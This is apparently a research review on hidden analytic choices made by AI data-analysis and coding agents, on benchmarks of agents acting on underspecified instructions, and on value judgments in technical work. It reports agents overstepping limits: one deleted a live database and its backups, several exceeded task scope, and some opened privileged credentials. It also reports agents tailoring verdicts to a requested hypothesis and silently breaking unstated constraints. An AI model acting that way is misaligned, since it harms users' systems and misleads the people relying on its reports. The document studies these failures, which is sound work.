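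A more detailed specification can reduce disagreement between agents. When the researchers gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's original result. The details missing from the team's description evidently made little difference, though other teams' omissions might matter more.

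### Can a stated belief change the result?

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs but did not tell them to reach a particular result. One of the four questions they studied was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On average, agents with a pro-immigration belief reported that immigration increases support, and agents with the opposite belief reported that it reduces support. The gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A gap remained when Miao and colleagues had every agent estimate the same quantity.

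The two groups' results were almost identical after the first round but diverged as the agents decided what to try next. For example, two agents saw nearly the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent added controls for other differences between countries that might explain it. Either response could appear in a respectable paper. The choice of a final result then widened the gap.

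Across all four questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 78% of these were each passed by a majority of their reviewers.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result on the immigration question with newer models. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5), 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy barely changed their estimates.

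Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents given an anti-immigration belief with agents given no stated belief, a smaller contrast than between two opposing beliefs. They also averaged all the estimates each agent produced, so their measure excludes the agent's choice of which single result to report.

The researchers' agents could be swayed at a later step, when they judged whether their estimates supported the hypothesis. When the researchers asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%.

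This was possible because the request didn't specify how much evidence counts as support. Each run produced many estimates, most of them not statistically significant. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code often wrote down a rule first, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. When asked for supportive results, it more often wrote no rule, and of the 12 runs without a rule, at least 10 declared support. The threshold for "supported" is also an implementation choice, and someone who checked only the estimates would miss it.

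### Dollars or shares?

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much of the disagreement comes from individual choices in the analysis. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked how six aspects of market quality had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. It was modelled on a study in which 164 human teams analysed one set of financial data, and that study took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

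| Question | Spread of estimates (percentage points a year) | Most influential fork | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | absolute or signed values | 17% |
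| Realised spread | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% |

The second column gives the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates. One analytical choice explained most of the variance for three of the six questions, while the disagreement on the other three came from several choices.

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be right because the fund's price rose over the decade, so investors could trade fewer shares for more money. Agents that made the same choice produced almost identical estimates. Every estimate of the change in volume was statistically significant, so the usual measure of uncertainty did not show that the result depended on how volume was defined.

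A less obvious choice reversed the trend in market efficiency. Some agents measured how strongly one price movement predicts the next, since in an efficient market it shouldn't. Those that ignored whether this correlation was positive or negative found a typical increase of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%.

The choice of method differed between models. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used this kind of correlation, but all those running Claude Opus 4.6 used another standard measure, the variance ratio. Opus agents were also much more likely to use logarithms on three of the six questions. A user who picks the cheaper model may therefore also be picking a different statistical method. Running the same model again can also change the result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on writing code for data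 analysis and found that output varied even between runs with identical settings.

### Agreement by imitation

Gao and Xiao then tried to make the agents agree. First, two AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median estimate and 40% moved away from it.

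Next, the researchers showed every agent the five highest-rated reports, which had a much larger effect. Within the groups that settled on a shared measure, the range of estimates shrank by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the variance ratio, the measure in the top-rated reports.

The results on the volume question suggest that the agents were copying rather than reasoning. After reading the top reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If they had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they would mostly have moved in the same direction. In early trials, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some agents also found and copied others' output.

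A company that has several agents check each other's work should therefore be careful about treating their final agreement as confirmation. Gao and Xiao used simple prompts and a single round of review, and they acknowledge that a better design might do more.

### Ten published papers

In the second half of their study, Gao and Xiao used agents to look for influential forks in ten published papers from a leading management journal. One agent listed the choices the authors could have made, another rejected those it considered invalid, a third ran combinations of the most important remaining ones, and a fourth checked the code. This is a multiverse analysis, like the audit of CalEnviroScreen but much larger, with 1,755 estimates in all. The analysis cost between $28 and $96 per paper.

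The agents reproduced the main results of all ten papers. They then counted how many alternative analyses supported each conclusion, meaning that the effect had the published direction and was statistically significant. The best-supported result was supported by 78% of the alternative analyses, and the conclusions of two papers were supported by none. The effect usually had the published direction in more analyses than it was significant in.

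The papers often said little or nothing about the choices that mattered most. One was the level at which to calculate uncertainty. If a policy applies to whole districts, a thousand people in one district don't provide a thousand independent tests of it. One paper evaluated something that applied to whole areas but calculated uncertainty for smaller units within them. Calculating it for whole areas raised the p-value of the main result from below 0.001 to 0.150, so it was no longer significant. For another paper, 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome gave a significant result, compared with 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

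Five of the papers also made a specific statement about their methods that their own data contradicted. For example, one claimed that calculating uncertainty at the higher level didn't change its results, but every main result lost its significance when the calculation was done that way. The riskiest choices tended to be those that looked too routine to discuss. When authors had identified and explained an important choice, the tests often supported them.

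These tests depend on which alternatives an agent judges to be valid, much as the instability of California's index depends on which versions count as reasonable. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached the same overall verdict as the first model on six of the ten papers. On three of the other four, the models disagreed about which significance test to use. For one of these three papers, 78% of the analyses supported the main result under the first model's test, and none did under the second's.

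In the fourth disagreement, the second model reported a survival rate of 46% instead of 10% because it never considered a control variable that the first had included in every analysis. Gao and Xiao chose some of the ten papers deliberately, so the results don't show how common fragile findings are.

### Choices missing from the checklist

A multiverse analysis can vary only the analytic choices that someone has listed. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built software that compiles the list from the analysts' code instead of starting with a checklist. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 analyses by the original human teams.

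The software found 317 decision points. Of the most common ones, 60% had no counterpart in the fixed checklist that Bertran and colleagues had used to classify their agents' decisions. Some of the missing decision points came up in more than half of the analyses. A team that varied only the choices on the checklist would have underestimated how much the result could change.

Most of the 317 forks were rare. Balaji and colleagues classed 17 as pivotal, meaning that they came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts. The choice most strongly associated with an agent's verdict was how to estimate the standard errors, which express the uncertainty of a result. The treatment of players whose skin tone had no rating was also associated with it, and this is the same problem as clinic C's empty cell. The researchers did not assign the choices at random, so these associations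 don't establish that the choices caused the verdicts.

Reading an agent's report is not a reliable way to find its choices. The software recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions from the written reports alone, and about 53% of the human teams'. It classed 7% to 9% of decisions as silent, meaning they were in the code but not in the text. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. The total number of forks varied from about 281 to 317 between repeated runs of the software, but the common ones reappeared.

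### When every agent makes the same choice

Disagreement between agents shows that there is a choice to make, which is easy to miss when they all share a default. Gao and Xiao also gave their trading data to 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who saw only these results would have little reason to ask what "volume" meant, but the answer still depended on it, as the one agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8% a year.

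Suppose a user runs an analysis five times to see whether the answer is stable. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 used shares. If the rest used dollars, five runs drawn from the same mix would include both measures 91% of the time, compared with about 13% for five Codex runs. Repeating the analysis is therefore a good check only when agents vary in their choices. Gao and Xiao warn that if AI analysts converged on one method, the result would be "an invisible sensitivity to whichever option the models happen to share".

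Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) documented such habits in *AI "Errors"* by giving GPT-5.2 the six questions about trading in European share-index futures that the 164 human teams had answered. These are the choices for the question about market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave extreme values as they are | 66% | 100% |
| Keep data from the market's opening and close | 76% | 100% |
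| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
| Analyse daily figures | 32% | 1% |

When the researchers recalculated the agents' results from each agent's main choices, the interquartile range fell to zero on two of the six questions. The agents' reported estimates varied more, and on one of those two questions they varied more than the human teams' estimates, so the agents must have differed in details that the recalculation left out.

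A choice that the agents share can also be better than the one human teams make. Many human teams used relative changes, which produce a strong downward bias when calculated from daily data and compounded over a year. Some of the recalculated human estimates fell below −100,000% a year. The agents avoided this method. Menkveld (2026), in a blog post also called *AI "Errors"*, describes their avoidance of it as a "benevolent" kind of error and adds that treating the human results as the gold standard is open to debate.

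Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that a choice is right. Fitting a trend avoided a known bias, but leaving extreme values alone is harder to defend as a universal rule. Removing a value that records a real market crash would hide the most important day in the data, but an analyst should probably remove one that is a recording error.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers. This would probably have exposed the choice between dollars and shares, but it can't expose a default that both providers' models have in common. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, as did the GPT-5.2 agents in the similar European study. Gao and Xiao think this may be partly because they asked the agents for an average yearly change.

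Alizadeh and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general loss of variety. Codex's runs used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. But the agents still had strong defaults on particular choices. Claude Code's main analysis put the number of immigrants in a country and the number of recent arrivals into the same statistical model, while Codex and all the human teams in the comparison analysed them separately. Both agents also seldom included Eastern European countries, so their analyses, though varied overall, mostly left out the same people. These countries appeared in 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's, compared with 25% of the human teams' work.

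Similar defaults could have wider effects as AI tools become common in research. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses the concern that researchers may adopt a tool's methodological choices without knowing what they are or why someone made them. If different laboratories rely on the same model, their agreement provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

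Human reviewers don't reliably think of alternative analyses they haven't been shown. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people for their views on a question, showed them AI-generated analyses and then asked again. People who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, moved too far towards that result. When asked what they would try next, they rarely suggested a specific alternative. People who saw several analyses relied less on the extreme result, and seeing a selection of three gave most of the benefit of seeing all nine.

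### From research questions to decisions about people

All these experiments concern research questions rather than the allocation of loans, school places or grants, so they can't show how often an agent's choices would change who receives one. The problem may be harder to notice in allocation because other researchers can reanalyse a published dataset, but a health authority that asks for a ranking of clinics will usually run one agent once and receive one list. A clinic's grant could then depend on which run the authority happened to get, just as a loan can depend on which of several equally accurate models a lender uses.

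The agents in the many-analyst experiments also ran on models older than the current ones, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Gao and Xiao used the newer Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 for the ten published papers, and GPT-6 Astra to check the choice of significance tests in four of them. Newer models may already have lost some of these habits, such as counting volume in shares, and acquired others. But however good a model is at statistics, it can't determine whether the user meant dollars or shares if nothing in the request or its context settles it. The agent would have to ask or report both.

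## AI agents that act on incomplete instructions

When a request leaves something open, an agent can ask about it, state an assumption or silently pick an option. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test which response agents choose by removing or blurring part of the instructions in tasks that were fully specified. Agents usually carry on, and they seldom ask about a gap that doesn't stop them from finishing.

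### Guessing which object to delete

In operations work on software systems, a wrong guess can do lasting damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test system, deleted the company's live database and backups. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts.

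The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task and kept the system and the correct action the same. The versions differ in three ways:

- **Intent:** four levels of how clearly the instruction states the action.
- **Target:** four levels, from an object's exact name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Possible damage:** two levels, depending on whether the instruction places the work on a contained system or on a shared or live one.

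The agents could run commands without asking for permission. Afterwards, a program compared the system with its earlier state. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what was intended and nothing more. It counted as overstepping if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named the exact target, and still acted in 59.5% when the target was vaguest. Of the runs in which they acted, 67.9% succeeded safely with an exact target, compared with 8.6% with the vaguest. Unclear intent reduced the share of safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, because agents could often work out the action if they knew the target.

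The amount of damage an agent could do had almost no effect on how often it acted. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones, and none of the five agents' rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two. The test was mild, since it compared only two levels of possible damage and varied only the wording.

Depending on the agent, agents exceeded the intended scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract gives the higher range for all runs, but its results contradict this.) This was most common in tasks that work through shared systems, at 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. In tasks that change a single object, such as a file or a software package, it happened in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. Ji and colleagues explain that a change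 to a shared system can affect much more than the object the user named. However, other differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap.

### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares gaps in instructions about the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and summarising access logs. Each task has one version with complete instructions and six in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted each version three times in each of four software setups, for a total of 20,160 runs.

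The researchers scored two outcomes separately. Completion means the agent produced the required result through the required steps. Compliance means it obeyed the constraints in the complete version, including any that its own instructions left out. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could be scored as not completing the task.

With complete instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%. These are the results for the other six versions.

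| Gap in the instructions | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

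Agents usually cannot finish a task when the instructions leave out the goal, and they asked about the task in almost a third of those runs. When a constraint was missing instead, agents completed slightly more runs than they did with complete instructions and asked in fewer than one in twenty, but no run both completed the task and complied with the missing constraint.

The 4.7% doesn't show how often agents would break unstated rules in ordinary work, because the tasks included tools that gave access to restricted material. Scoring agents against rules nobody told them may seem unfair, but the difference in how often they asked doesn't depend on this scoring. Some of the material should also have made a careful worker stop. In one task, agents that hadn't been told the constraint opened the credentials for an account's most powerful user, although agents with complete instructions had finished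 the same task without them.

An agent can break a rule and still produce work that looks perfect. One DeepSeek model produced 12 reports on the same access logs, half with complete instructions and half with ambiguous constraints. The reports were byte-for-byte identical, so nobody could have told from them alone which five runs had violated the constraints.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result for the same agent and task with complete instructions. This raised the share of runs that both completed the task and complied from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The second gain was small because agents rarely asked when constraints were missing. With answers, the runs in which they did ask would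 have succeeded about 65% of the time.

### How much can a question recover?

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask a simulated user about missing information. They took long tasks from three existing benchmarks and used a language model to find information that agents would need and couldn't easily guess. They then deleted one or two pieces of it from each task, producing 285 incomplete tasks. The simulated user knew the original instructions and answered questions about the deleted parts.

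The clearest results come from 100 tasks that require agents to use various software tools. A model passed if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, nobody to ask | Incomplete, with a user to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
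| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the fall partly reflects the researchers' choice of tasks, half of which agents had always failed without the deleted information. The recovery is more informative. Being able to ask questions restored between 43% and 67% of the lost performance.

How often a model asks also depends on the kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on these tasks but in only 11% on a set of programming tasks, where having a user available didn't raise its pass rate. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts on the programming tasks, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%.

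Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than deleting it. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about the vague phrase but more easily noticed when a detail was missing. The AM-Bench results fit this pattern for goals and context, which agents asked about more often when they were missing than when they were ambiguous.

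Other gaps appear only once the work has begun. An analyst sees clinic C's empty cell, for example, only after opening the table. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks of this kind, half of them database questions and half programming. Each task contains three to five gaps, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. One database question is about "overcrowded" schools but doesn't define the word. Another is about an overall rating, but the database has seven similar rating columns.

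On the database questions, four models passed 86% to 91% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61% of the gaps in its instructions. When the researchers prevented it from inspecting the database, it asked about only 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of these gaps.

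Agents sometimes notice a problem but don't ask about it. In 45% of one class of Opus 4.6's failures, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database questions also improved its programming.

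### The effect of the harness

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. With the same model, an agent can ask questions much more often in one harness than in another. In UnderSpecBench, an agent using the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. In OpenCode, the agent more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking anything.

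Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness offers the model a specific tool for asking the user, which would make asking an obvious next step. They did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode. The model also affected how often the agent asked. In OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

AM-Bench shows that no harness makes every model more likely to ask. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. But the same change of harness had opposite effects on two of the models.

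| Model | Asked in NullClaw | Asked in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.5% | 19.4% |

A health authority that switched harnesses but kept the same model could therefore get an agent that asks far fewer questions, without anyone having decided that it should.

The wording of an agent's standing instructions also affects how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy. It also completed fewer of the checked steps when told the user was busy, 56.0% compared with 64.9%, so whether asking less is better depends on how much interruptions disrupt the user.

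### Do newer models say what they assume?

An agent that doesn't ask about missing details can still tell the user what it assumed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 86 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Most GPT and Claude models, except some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Google's models and Alibaba's Qwen models more often filled in missing information without mentioning it. In one of the paper's examples, a travel plan assumes the user has a car. A user who relies on public transport might discover this only after booking a room.

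This habit is hard to change with an instruction. Song and colleagues told two of Google's Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way they normally used least. The larger model did so in 11.6% of cases, up from 1.6%, and the smaller one stayed at 1.6%. Other models may follow such instructions better. Asking a model about its habits is also unreliable. The models' descriptions of their usual behaviour matched what they did on only about half of the 23 behaviours studied.

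*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that agents that search for information and write reports most often answered incomplete questions without recognising that anything was missing. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking, and this didn't guarantee a better answer. A stated assumption is still useful when the gap involves a value choice, because the reader can see the choice and object to it.

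The newest models in these studies are from the GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 generation. The UnderSpecBench agents ran on older, mostly smaller models. Models released since may ask more often, but these studies can't show whether they do.

### What users complain about

Users have complained both that agents ask too few questions and that they ask too many. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents carried out their work. They found 6,623 failures, and two of their categories concern escalation, which is when an agent refers a decision to a human.

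| Complaint | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| The agent asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

A further 498 complaints were about agents that went beyond the task. These numbers don't measure how often each problem occurs, since people post about what annoys them and most posts came from communities that discuss coding or running models at home. Users also complain only about what they notice, so hidden choices will be underrepresented.

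The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 of them rating each kind of failure. Users considered unnecessary questions a mild problem, with an average severity of 1.9 out of 5. They rated acting without asking as both more serious and harder to notice. Across all 23 categories, the failures users considered most serious also tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. User feedback is therefore a poor signal for developers, because users can easily complain about too many interruptions but may never find out about a decision the agent should have brought to them.

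### Nobody has tested a missing-data rule

None of these benchmarks removes a weight, a missing-data rule or a tie-breaking rule, and no published test appears to do so. The closest is *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that build predictive models.

In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column of a table the agent should predict. For example, "predict count" in a bike-rental task became "predict value", and the table contained two columns, val_1 and val_2. One was the real target and the other was a decoy designed to look equally plausible. In another 61 tasks, they replaced the name of the scoring metric with a phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure".

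Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the first group of tasks, about as often as a coin toss would. They didn't mention the ambiguity in any of these tasks, and their code ran and produced normal-looking results. Letting the agents ask one question recovered much of the lost performance in both groups of tasks. But Stoisser and colleagues could not find a prompt that made agents ask only when a task was ambiguous.

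*AgenticDataBench* (2026) includes handling missing data among the skills it tests. But its example task specifies which rule to use, so that task tests whether the agent can apply a rule, not whether it notices when the instructions omit one.

Such tests are missing partly because of how researchers build benchmarks. Automatic scoring usually needs a right answer. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap in the instructions only if there was one objectively correct way to fill it and an agent couldn't guess it. Pu and colleagues discarded tasks in which every agent gave the same sensible answer to the shortened request, even though that answer was wrong for the original. For instance, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a reasonable request for all users.

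Clinic C's missing figure would probably fail both requirements. It can be handled in more than one defensible way, with no single correct choice, and agents with the same default would all return the same plausible ranking. Rules that make sense for measuring an agent's competence therefore tend to exclude value choices.

These other tests give only indirect evidence of what agents would do when their instructions lack a rule for missing data. An agent that can't tell which of three branches to delete can easily see that its instructions are incomplete, and if it guesses wrong, somebody will probably miss the deleted branch. By contrast, an agent's code for ranking clinics produces a complete list whether it skips an empty cell or fills it in, and the list doesn't show which it did. In this respect, the missing rule is more like a missing constraint in AM-Bench than a missing goal, which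 suggests that agents would seldom ask about it.

The agents in UnderSpecBench were about as likely to act when an instruction put a live system at risk as when it did not, so there is little reason to expect higher stakes, such as a clinic losing a grant, to make them ask for clarification more often.

This inference could be wrong. The constraints in AM-Bench mostly concern access and permissions, and agents may pay more attention to missing data because statistics textbooks discuss it at length. In Balaji and colleagues' study, the agents' written reports revealed most of their decisions, so an agent might well report its rule even if it didn't ask about it first. If agents notice a tie, they might also ask about it more often than about an empty cell, because two clinics tied for the last grant closely resemble two branches that fit the same description.

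Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by giving agents the clinic table with and without a rule for missing figures, and recording whether they ask, state their choice in the answer or say nothing. The score would depend on whether the authority learned that there was a choice, so the test wouldn't need a correct ranking.

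## When a technical choice is a value choice

Some gaps in a specification require a value choice, while others require only better data or more careful code. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about where values enter technical work, first in science and more recently in algorithms.

### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep values out of their work, even when they only want to know what is true. The argument has four steps:

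1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would want to be much surer about the drug.

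How sure someone should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that accepting a false hypothesis does harm a, rejecting a true one does harm b, and the hypothesis is true with probability p. The expected harm is (1 − p) × a from accepting it and p × b from rejecting it, so accepting is better if p is above a / (a + b). If selling a toxic drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the manufacturer needs to be 99.9% sure that the drug is safe. If selling faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough. Tests on the drug can help to estimate p, but they can't show how bad each mistake would be.

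Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that scientists also take such risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. In 1978, for example, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The third time, seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify the slides and took a majority vote.

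If a pathologist classes borderline growths as harmless, dioxin may look safer than it is, and weak regulation could then harm public health. Classing them as tumours could instead burden industry with unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally spread such errors evenly between the groups, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses. A regulator who saw only the final counts would not know which error the pathologists had been more willing to risk.

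### Can scientists just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The same probability might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to vaccinate a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer will suit only one of them, whereas reporting the probability lets each decide.

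Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 95%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that the objection was serious. Jeffrey also conceded that the proposal looks little like actual science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities.

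Douglas's dioxin case is a more practical answer to Jeffrey. Someone classifies the borderline slides before anyone calculates a probability, and the doctor, vet or regulator who receives the number can't undo that classification. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

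Jeffrey's advice is useful to anyone who publishes a number for others to act on. An evaluator can follow it by reporting how many of a model's replies were unreadable and giving the score with and without them, which leaves the decision to the reader. The advice is less useful when the program has to act. A scorecard can show a 35% risk of default, but if the lender's software applies a cut-off, whoever set the cut-off has decided how to weigh bad loans against refusing people who would have repaid.

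### From scientists to algorithms

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson extends the argument to machine learning. Like scientists, learning programs draw conclusions about new cases from limited evidence, so their designers have to decide which errors to tolerate. An image-recognition program that is right 75% of the time may be good enough to turn on office lights when someone walks in, but not to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

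Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers could use Jeffrey's defence, since the program only produces a score and the judge makes the decision. Johnson answers that such scores sway judges, and most machine learning programs also classify people or make decisions about them. Johnson leaves open whether a program could calculate probabilities without relying on values.

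In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. An invented example shows why this is hard to fix. Two groups of 100 defendants reoffend at different rates, and a program labels each person high or low risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| People labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
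| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of the low-risk who reoffend | 10% | 10% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, which seems fair, but someone in group 1 who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as someone in group 2 who won't reoffend. Researchers have proved that if the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalise the meaning of the labels and both error rates unless its predictions are perfect. The same limit applies to human judges.

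The argument from inductive risk explains some hidden value choices, but others come from deciding what to measure or what counts as fair. People who knew exactly who went on to reoffend could still disagree about which kind of equality matters most. Boston's processing order was a decision about which children should have priority, and it involved no uncertain hypothesis.

### Two correct measures with opposite results

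Suppose a government wants to know whether health inequality is falling, and it has these death rates for two groups.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per thousand, group A | 20 | 10 |
| Deaths per thousand, group B | 10 | 4 |
| Difference | 10 | 6 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2.5 |

Inequality fell if the government measures it by the difference between the groups' death rates, and rose if it uses the ratio. Both calculations are correct. The difference shrank because group A's death rate fell by more, 10 per thousand compared with 6, but the ratio grew because that was a smaller proportional fall, 50% compared with 60%.

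In *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, Harper, King and colleagues (2010) found this pattern in deaths from prostate cancer in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference between the rates for Black and white men fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. The reverse can happen when health gets worse. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among men with little education and from 8.6% to 17.1% among those with more, so the difference between the two groups grew while the ratio fell.

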